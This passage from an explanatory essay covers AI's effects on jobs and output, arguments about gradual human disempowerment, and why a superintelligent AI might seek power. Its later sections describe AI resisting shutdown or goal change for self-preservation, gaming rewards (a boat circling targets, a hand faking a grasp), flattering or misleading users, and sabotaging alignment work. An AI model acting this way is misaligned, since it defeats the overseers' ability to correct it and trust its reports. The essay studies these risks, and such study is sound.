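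Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey most often gave delay of this kind as the reason for their modest growth forecasts, and it is central to "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Current use of AI fits the argument. About 18 percent of American firms were using AI at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data reported in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026). Some surveys give far higher figures, but a company can use AI somewhere without reorganising around it. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that the executives perceived larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure.

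Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said in an interview that most companies had not yet used AI on a large scale (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). Others had become less productive for now because they had hired people to work out how to use it. Perhaps 10 percent had learned how and were seeing large gains. Furman expects the other companies to catch up, and thinks annual productivity growth could rise from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, but he does not expect the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

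AI could spread faster than electricity did. Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* that businesses have adopted AI faster than they adopted personal computers and the internet at comparable stages. A company can start using new software over its existing internet connection, and AI agents can do some of the work of fitting it into the business. But someone has to build and install each robot.

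Slow adoption also delays full automation without preventing it. If AI followed electricity's timetable, starting with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the transition would end in the 2070s. By 2050, the last year in the survey, AI would be roughly where electricity was in 1920. A modest forecast for 2050 is therefore compatible with the economy Restrepo describes arriving later. Governments could use the extra decades to change tax systems, spread the ownership of capital and decide which powers humans should keep.

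### The tasks that machines cannot do

Growth could also stay modest even if machines became extremely good at most tasks, because the remaining tasks would limit total output. If people still did five of the ten steps in the chair workshop, output could not rise much beyond double, however fast the machines became. A doubling spread over 25 years would add about 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. If people did only one step in ten, output could rise tenfold, or by 9.6 percent a year over the same period. The remaining human work also tends to take up a growing part of spending, because automated goods become cheap and human work does not, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

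Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, made the best-known pessimistic estimate in 2024. He calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. As Karger and colleagues explain, he judged that most of the tasks AI could affect were either of low value or ones it could not yet do reliably. Two other estimates from 2024 that they cite range from 0.25 to 1.3 percentage points. All of these estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because they relied on lists of tasks suited to the AI of the time, and AI can now do many tasks that would not have been on those lists.

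The limit that human tasks place on growth rises as machines take over more of them, and AGI would remove it. Growth could accelerate further if AI also automated research, because new ideas would no longer depend on the number of human scientists. Karger and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's estimate of roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

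Other bottlenecks would remain even then. Some economists in the survey pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Carollo and colleagues report that prices have already risen for memory chips and other goods that data centres need. Shortages like these could slow an automated economy for a long time, but they would give people no reason to expect work or influence in it. A shortage of electricity, for example, makes electricity more valuable, which benefits whoever owns the power stations.

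### New work and the preference for people

Automation has repeatedly created work that nobody foresaw, and it can also increase demand for jobs that already exist. The economist Ilian Mihov told Feng that hospitals need more radiologists now that AI can read scans, because a radiologist with AI can handle many more images. Automatic translation of eBay listings increased exports by 17.5 percent, according to earlier research described in Fortune (2026). The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune that AI could similarly help workers by making it easier to hire people who speak another language.

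Some customers also prefer to deal with a person. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected care and service jobs to grow from about 46 percent of the labour force in 2025 to 57 percent in 2050 if AI progress was rapid. This broad category includes shops, transport, schools and hospitals. The economists were most confident about personal services, personal care and health professions, where workers usually deal with people face to face.

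Radiologists benefit from AI only as long as hospitals still need them for part of the job, and AGI would end that need. A preference for human workers could last longer, but Restrepo's reply about the missing human touch applies here too. People who would choose a human therapist slightly worse than the machine might not choose one who is far worse.

Employers and governments could also choose to keep people in jobs that machines can do. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Furman estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35 people at the Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it, but he treats whether AI should replace them as a separate and more important question. One reason to keep junior staff is that they learn by doing the work that AI can now take over. Jobs kept for such reasons could give people income and purpose, but only as long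 as somebody was willing to pay for them.

### What has happened to jobs and output so far

Employment figures can show whether machines are replacing workers on a large scale, which would be an early step towards gradual disempowerment, but not who makes the important decisions. Healthy wages are little reassurance about the future, since in Korinek and Suh's simulations wages rise before they collapse. The figures are also almost no help in judging the risk of a takeover by a superintelligent system or by armed robots, since either could happen in a country with full employment.

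The United States shows no sign of mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4 percent in November 2026, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000 when economists had expected a clear increase (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). Labour force participation was 61.8 percent, so it has already fallen by half as much as economists in the survey expected between early 2025 and early 2030. Not all of that fall is due to AI, because the population is ageing and, as the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua, net immigration was close to zero. Hourly wages rose by 3 percent over the year, less than the inflation rate of 3.7 percent (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026).

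Young workers provide the clearest evidence of an effect. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the payroll records of millions of American workers through June 2026. After November 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks and grew by about 10 percent in occupations less exposed to AI. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

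The details are consistent with AI being the cause. In a summary of the revised study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists report that the gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly assists workers, employment is flat or rising. Young people have lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice.

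Many economists have blamed high interest rates for rising graduate unemployment (Chivers, *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, 2026). In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that high rates did not explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring well. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

Even so, they do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences appeared before AI was in wide use, and the gap in their data is larger than in national surveys. Karger and colleagues describe a study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI.

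Call centres are a useful test because answering customers' questions is one of the jobs AI seems best able to take over. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) puts worldwide employment in the industry 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has been lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, which had not happened in any of the previous 62. In middle-income countries, call centres used to grow in step with other office work, but since the release of ChatGPT they have stalled or shrunk while other white-collar employment has kept growing. Only about 11 percent of workers who move to another job reach better-paid roles such as technical support or software. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

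The decline is still small and not universal. In the Philippines, the wider outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That industry also includes information technology and other office services, so it can grow even if some call centres shrink.

So far, AI has affected output mainly through spending on it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how the American economy would have performed without the data-centre boom. He found that construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Spending on them had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but most of the increase went on imported equipment, which does not add to American output. The effect was about 0.6 percent when he included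 the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more.

None of that comes from AI doing useful work. Furman believes AI has also begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues conclude that the recent improvement in American productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and code. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, and think most of the change in the labour market is yet to come.

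## Could people lose control of an automated society if no AI seeks power?

In principle, most people could lose control. It is harder to explain how everyone could, including the owners of AI companies and the leaders of powerful states, unless their AI systems also worked against them. The dispute is largely about why governments, companies and cultures serve people today, and whether they would still do so once they no longer needed anyone's work.

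### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims, which in simplified form are:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these institutions in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do the work and the thinking without which the institutions would stop.
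3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems will be better than people at earning the rewards.
5. When people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to keep it in the others.
6. The losses add up until people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps cannot even keep themselves alive.

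This argument does not require any AI system to seek power, because each decision to replace a person can make sense on its own. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because AI chooses better, and its competitors do the same or lose customers. Employers must pay a minimum wage and social security contributions for human staff, while few such rules apply to AI. Students stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, so people become less useful even before the machines arrive.

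Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to overlook how much institutions depend on people, because no society has ever managed without them. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but even the worst needed people to run the economy and staff the police. A government that failed to meet its people's basic needs would eventually collapse.

Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them. Some ideas spread because they are useful, such as recipes or money, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most ideas, a ruinous ideology could keep spreading. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users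 posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could soon bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

Two related arguments describe slow declines that could end in sudden collapse. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that machine learning would make people much better at getting whatever they can measure. A police force might, for example, reduce the number of reported crimes by making crimes harder to report. Christiano also expected some systems to learn to expand their own influence, which could turn a slow decline into a sudden breakdown. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how harms such as manipulation, security threats, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse. The scenario of Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require a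 collapse, because institutions could work extremely well for purposes that had less and less to do with people.

### A state that lives on taxes from AI companies

Most governments today depend heavily on taxes from their citizens, which gives them a reason to keep those citizens productive. Suppose training a nurse costs a government €20,000 and raises the nurse's earnings by €10,000 a year. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back €3,000 a year, or €120,000 over a 40-year career. Even a ruler who cared only about revenue would pay for the training. Kulveit and colleagues point out that authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, and that this helped turn both into democracies.

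Suppose AI does nearly all the work. If a government spends €20,000 training a nurse, it gets no tax back because nobody hires the nurse, while the same money spent on power lines for a data centre raises taxable profits. If AI companies pay 95 percent of all taxes, a strike by the entire population threatens at most 5 percent of the government's revenue. A single company that pays 30 percent could threaten far more by moving its data centres abroad. Ministers would still want votes, but they would have a strong reason to put the company's demands first.

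The government could tax the AI companies and give everyone an income. This would keep people out of poverty, but it would also reverse the old relationship, in which citizens funded the government. Officials who could stop a person's only income would have great power over that person. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people would rely on the state to protect them from the economy when neither needed them any longer.

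Other checks on the government could weaken at the same time. AI systems could predict protests and stop them before they grew, and machines would obey orders to fire on a crowd, which soldiers sometimes refuse. AI might draft laws so complex that nobody could follow them without AI help. Politicians would still make the decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Each step would be attractive because AI officials would be cheap and take no bribes, and because rival countries would be using them too.

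The best historical evidence for this mechanism comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites these states to argue that governments should tax AI early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It exaggerates in claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Most Saudi and Omani citizens live fairly comfortably, although they have little say in how their countries are run.

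Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so the source of a government's money does not alone determine how it treats its people. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but it is weaker evidence about a country where nobody's work is worth anything.

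### Losing influence while living well

Saudi Arabia roughly illustrates relative disempowerment in politics. In an AI-run state of this kind, crime might be low, officials honest and public services excellent. Elections would continue but change very little. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would treat people as an inefficiency or a security risk, and take away basic freedoms because it had nothing to lose by doing so.

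Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural disempowerment to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and share it more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture could similarly flourish while AI systems produced most of what people read and watched. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems would make culture mainly for one another, or use it to manipulate people for ends that people neither shared nor understood.

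According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. People often delegate decisions without giving up control. Shareholders, for example, let managers run a company but can vote to replace them. An automated society could therefore leave nearly every decision to AI and still be under human control, as long as people could change its goals and take back authority.

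### Would owners with loyal AI advisers lose control?

The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that at least some people would keep that ability. He accepts that people would stop earning wages, but some would still own companies, land and data centres, and AI advisers could invest for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of the compute they run on, because companies can quickly create more AI workers. The systems would then have nothing to save and could not buy up the economy. If they earned more than that cost, governments could tax the excess.

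People with money would also influence culture, because they would decide what to watch, read and buy. Those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were doing well. As for the state, Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of the top AI companies, could lose power while they had truthful, superintelligent advisers. Their advisers would warn them in time, and there would be few enough leaders to reach an agreement.

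Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are really cases of either misaligned AI or a few people gaining power at everyone else's expense. He guesses that aligned AI leaving every human disempowered is ten times less likely than either of those. But he agrees that market forces could strip most people of influence while a small elite kept its own, even if nobody in that elite was plotting to take over.

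He also doubts that AI systems could stay slightly misaligned for long. Disempowerment would take years, and during that time millions of AI systems could do alignment research at more than 100 times human speed. If they were reasonably well aligned, they would help make their successors better aligned. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the main problem would be AI that seeks power rather than gradual disempowerment.

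### Property, culture and institutions

Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that people own things only as long as the state enforces their rights. Davidson answered that this is already true. One of Kulveit's co-authors said the difference is that workers who lose their savings can earn more, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. This gives ordinary shareholders good reason to worry, but less reason to the people who control the state, since they decide whose property it protects.

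The same co-author noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, and so could not share in their growth. Davidson thought this would concentrate wealth among the investors who had access. That concentration would not explain how AI systems came to own anything.

Kulveit's stronger reply is that culture shapes what people want. Having more money than AI systems would not protect people whose wishes came from AI-made content. He says, for example, that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing debate on American Twitter, and even the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson objected that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But people already produce clickbait because it pays, and shareholders can profit from content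 they would never choose to read.

Some evidence suggests that people like AI responses that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs of "situational disempowerment", meaning that the chatbot might distort users' picture of reality, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depended on their values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word, and some users later regretted sending such messages.

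Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. These conversations also became more common in the feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, and the mix of users giving feedback may have changed. The findings make Davidson's expectation that people would choose truthful advisers less certain. However, they concern individuals, and a person can let a chatbot write a love letter without losing any influence over the government.

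Kulveit argues that a state's AI systems would serve the state as an institution, not whoever led it. If an American president personally controlled all the government's AI systems, the country would be moving from a republic to a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would fight that. If the systems served the state as a whole, the president might end up signing whatever they produced. Davidson asks why presidents would not see this coming and change the systems' goals. Kulveit does not explain in reply how such an attempt would fail, and this is the largest gap in the argument that everyone would lose control.

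Another co-author suggested that leaders might not try. Some would accept a bargain in which they stayed rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI systems could do anything. Leaders who refused might fall behind those who accepted, so even the far-sighted would feel pressure to agree. Safe AI might also perform worse than unsafe AI, in which case companies would use the unsafe kind to stay competitive, even though they knew how to build safe AI.

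Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says that gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI does what its developers want and settles conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. He accepts that it could not happen if AI did what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Davidson thinks that even the weaker kind of alignment would make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

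Davidson also tried to construct a convincing version. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms build products on their models. People get ahead of one another by using AI systems that spend part of what they produce on projects of no value to anyone. Over time, people come to believe this is fine. They prefer AI that flatters them and take warnings as insults. In the end, the systems keep more than 99 percent of the resources they handle, and anyone who stops using them cannot compete.

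Davidson found this more persuasive than he had expected, but still unlikely. One of his reasons is that culture often changes because older generations die, and he expects people in such a future to live very long lives. One of the original paper's co-authors replied that older people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they stop working and become isolated, and that almost everyone could end up in the same position.

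### How kings lost power

Kulveit used the British tax authority to show that formal power can become empty. Its predecessors began collecting customs for the king around the 13th century, when kings had a real say in setting the duties and spending the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer sets them or decides how to spend the money.

A reader of the exchange objected that British kings did not lose power gradually or by accident. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II also defied it, and his opponents overthrew him and chose a replacement who accepted much weaker powers. In France, Louis XVI resisted the assembly and was executed. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those who refused. On this account, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries followed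 by surrender in others, which is close to the traditional picture of an AI takeover.

The same reader thought persuasion was a better parallel. The French court read Voltaire, who was wittier than the aristocracy's defenders, and some aristocrats came to think they should have less power. AI systems that wrote most of the world's best books and films might similarly persuade people that they should have less power. The reader doubted this would succeed, because pro-human groups could use AI to make equally engaging work with a small fraction of the resources.

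The history supports Kulveit's point that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it doesn't show that rulers lose power without noticing. Charles I knew what Parliament wanted from him, and the people who took power from kings had armies and wanted to rule.

### Is it bad to hand decisions to AI?

Davidson questions whether people should try to keep making the decisions. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares letting them overrule a well-aligned superintelligence to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He thinks people could get more of what they want by handing over control than by keeping it.

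This is a serious objection to treating every automated decision as a loss, but it depends on the AI systems staying aligned and on people being able to tell whether they are. People can correct a mistake about alignment only while they can still take decisions back, so they have to be right about it before they lose that ability.

Legal rights might not be enough to keep people in control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, says that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) explains how such a power can weaken through lack of use. It compares modern decision-makers to China's Ming emperors, who had the power to approve documents while officials wrote the drafts. The safest choice for an official today is to approve whatever an AI system drafts, because an official who wrongly overrules the system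 takes all the blame, while one who wrongly follows it can blame the system.

Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research organisation RAND, gives three reasons in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) why such a loss of control could become permanent. The first is that AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back. The other two would apply even if no AI system resisted. People might have lost the skills to use that power, and removing AI from thousands of organisations that had come to depend on it would be complicated and expensive.

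### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks that people would not lose control this way, or at least not without resisting. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), he criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He argues that their scenarios contain many feedback loops that make the slide worse and none that slow it. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Protests against AI already include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and the 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on its use.

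Jedlička expects politics to divide over AI. People whose jobs and wealth depended on the AI industry could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", while people who had lost work or independence could become "anti-AI radicals". Many of the radicals would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than workers displaced by earlier machines. Countries would also take different paths. The European Union and China would not necessarily follow the United States, because the EU has strong traditions of regulation and social protection and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy.

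The expectation of superintelligence could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect or stop AI development. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". A prediction that people will lose control could therefore help prevent that outcome.

The criticism is fair, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest mainly to explain how an AI-powered police force could prevent it. But Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power. A strike also works only while the employer needs the strikers. The screenwriters could stop production in 2023 because studios could not make films without them. Resistance would therefore be most likely to succeed early, while people are still useful, but most of them would not yet have felt much harm.

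Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up part of AI's economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies could eventually be those whose citizens have the least influence. Jedlička shows that countries are likely to start out on different paths, but does not show that the more cautious ones could stay on theirs despite competition from the others.

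Davidson thinks a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond with AI's help, so most of the work could wait. This assumes people could recognise the problem while they were still able to act. Boudreaux doubts there would be a clear moment when people lost control, because each new convenience would feel like a relief.

### Attempts to measure human influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggested in 2025 that researchers track signs of lost human influence, such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of new laws. Moon and Boudreaux took a more mathematical approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to study decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle an outcome if they agree. A decisive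 coalition is minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to settle the outcome.

In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members are enough to decide, and there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems replace two of the people, only one of those groups is all human. If AI systems replace a third person, the two remaining people cannot decide anything by themselves, while the three AI systems can decide everything without them. The number of people falls steadily from five to two, but people lose the ability to decide by themselves only at the third replacement.

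Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the number of decisive coalitions, how small they can be, and who belongs to them. They also describe a way for people to lose influence while keeping their votes. If AI reduces 100 options to three before the committee meets, five people may still vote, but they will never hear of the other 97. To detect this, researchers would need to know how the options were chosen as well as who voted. Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs, such as how often people overrule an AI recommendation and how much time they have to decide.

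In their model, the erosion ends when a single minimal coalition can decide everything. A human dictator would also meet that condition, so this result alone does not distinguish gradual disempowerment from Davidson's alternative, in which a few people hold all the power. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether the coalition's members were people or AI systems. Moon and Boudreaux have built a measuring tool but have not yet shown that human influence is falling.

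*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates how quickly governments could lose the ability to manage without AI. In the simulation, officials deal with visible crises first, experts in long-term planning leave or move to emergency work, and governments hand more decisions to AI because they have fewer people able to make them. The loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Rules that let people challenge AI decisions, and that reserve some attention for important long-term problems, delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These figures depend on the rates of decline Sahoo put into the model, so they illustrate the argument and are not a forecast.

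Developers could also build such measures into AI systems. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a person's power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proposes systems that would increase this power and share it fairly. The proposal does not yet cover people's ability to influence what others can achieve, which is a large part of political power. An AI system built this way could therefore give everyone more choice in their private lives while they lost their say over society.

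### The premise that matters most

Even critics such as Davidson accept, at least for the sake of argument, that AI could do people's work. The case for gradual disempowerment then depends most on the claim that people would also lose the influence they exert deliberately, through votes, property and laws, once they were no longer needed. If these rights kept their force, people could use them to tax AI companies, regulate AI-made culture and stop a loss of influence in one area from spreading to others. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts more weight on culture, because it shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state. But this is also a claim about how people could lose the use of their rights, in this case because they no longer wanted to exercise them.

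The historical evidence is mixed. England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with enormous wealth and political privileges but still lost power to entrepreneurs, an example Kulveit and colleagues take from the writer Beren Millidge. By contrast, most pensioners no longer work, but they vote in large numbers, and democratic governments are reluctant to cut their pensions. Workers also have reasons to protect pensions, because their parents rely on them and they expect to need them too. AI systems would have no such reason to protect the people they had replaced unless their developers gave them one.

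## Why might a superintelligent AI seek control?

The superintelligence route depends on an AI system seeking power, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen without one doing so. The usual argument for expecting a superintelligent system to seek power is that it could have almost any goal, and power would help it achieve nearly any goal it had. This argument does not assume that the system would be malicious or that anybody would design it to dominate.

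### Intelligence does not settle what an agent wants

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent system could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

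Realising that counting sand is pointless would change such a system's behaviour only if it already cared about doing something worthwhile. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing without ever making it try to win. Bostrom adds that the thesis could hold even if there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, because a system might plan superbly without being able to understand those truths.

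If the thesis is right, we cannot assume that an intelligent system will have good values. But the thesis is only about what is possible, not how likely bad values are. Developers choose how to train their systems, so the goals of real systems might cluster around what developers want.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Drivers, for example, have many different destinations, but almost all of them need to stop for fuel at some point. This example comes from If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page accompanying a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

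The standard example is a superintelligent system whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It places no value on its own survival, but it will make no more paperclips if someone switches it off, and fewer if someone gives it a new goal, such as making staples. More compute would help it design better machines, and more steel and electricity would let it run more of them. People could switch it off, change its goal or use the steel for something else, so it has a reason to stop them from interfering, even if it doesn't hate anyone. A system whose goal was to calculate digits of pi would have most of the same reasons to stay running, keep its goal and acquire resources.

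The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in a 2008 talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009). He claimed that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful. As he later put it in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a robot that is off can't play chess. He called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people feel no drive to file a tax return, but they file one because failing to would get in the way of other things they want.

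Bostrom lists five means that would serve many goals: surviving, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. For software, keeping its goals may matter more than survival, because a program can leave its work to a copy with the same goals. But an agent might sometimes change its goals, for example to convince others that it would keep a bargain.

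*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects outright the claim that agents have reason to keep their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to do what its goals require, and giving up the goal need not be irrational. The argument is less reassuring about an agent that plans ahead, because such an agent would decide whether to give up the goal while it still had it.

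Carlsmith gives a simple example of convergence from an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The designers rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps, which they used to build shelters or get over walls. They did this because it helped them win, not because they had a general wish for resources, and nobody had tried to discourage it.

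### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument. It models the world as a finite set of situations, called states, and a finite set of actions that move an agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

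They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there, across many possible reward functions:

power of state s = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most total reward the agent can expect if it starts in s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which it has already received. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, states that offer more options have more power. A dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

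Suppose an agent must either shut down permanently or enter one of three rooms and stay there. It cares only about its average reward over the long run. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four outcomes, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. With 999 rooms, shutdown would be best in only one case in a thousand.

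The general result depends on a kind of symmetry. If the outcomes available after one action include a copy of everything available after another, the action with more options is the better choice under at least as many reward functions as the other. The comparison counts every version of a reward function that can be made by swapping which states get which rewards. The result applies to many environments in which someone can shut the agent down. In a position in the video game Pac-Man where going left means death, for example, going right is better under most reward functions, including ones that look nothing like the game's usual scoring.

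These theorems apply only to an agent that follows an optimal policy in a finite world it can fully observe. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent cares about the distant future as much as the present. Real tasks rarely meet these conditions. The theorems also count every version of a reward function equally, whereas developers try to pick a good one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits. An agent can also seek power in their sense without harming anyone, as when a robot avoids a dead end to keep its options open, and they acknowledge that they have not shown when such an agent would take power away from others.

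Later work removed some of the conditions. A chapter in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Turner and Tadepalli for a broad class of decision-makers that need not be optimal but can be redirected from one goal to another. But Turner has warned that trained systems do not necessarily try to maximise the reward used to train them. The theorems are good evidence that power is useful in many environments, but much weaker evidence about what a particular trained system would do.

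### How training could produce unintended goals

Developers train a modern AI system by strengthening whatever behaviour scores well, rather than by writing a goal into it. According to Carlsmith, this can go wrong in two ways.

The score can fail to capture what the developers want. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to race a boat by rewarding it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In another, people rated how well a robot hand grasped an object, and the hand learned to move so that it only appeared to grasp it. Mistakes like these are easy to fix in a simple game, but harder to notice when the system does work that its developers cannot fully follow.

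A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the score is right, as the game-playing agent did when it went to the coin's old spot. Suppose developers reward a system for escaping mazes, and every exit in training has a green arrow beside it. The system may learn to look for green arrows, and nobody will notice until it enters a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting sex and status, and many use contraception.

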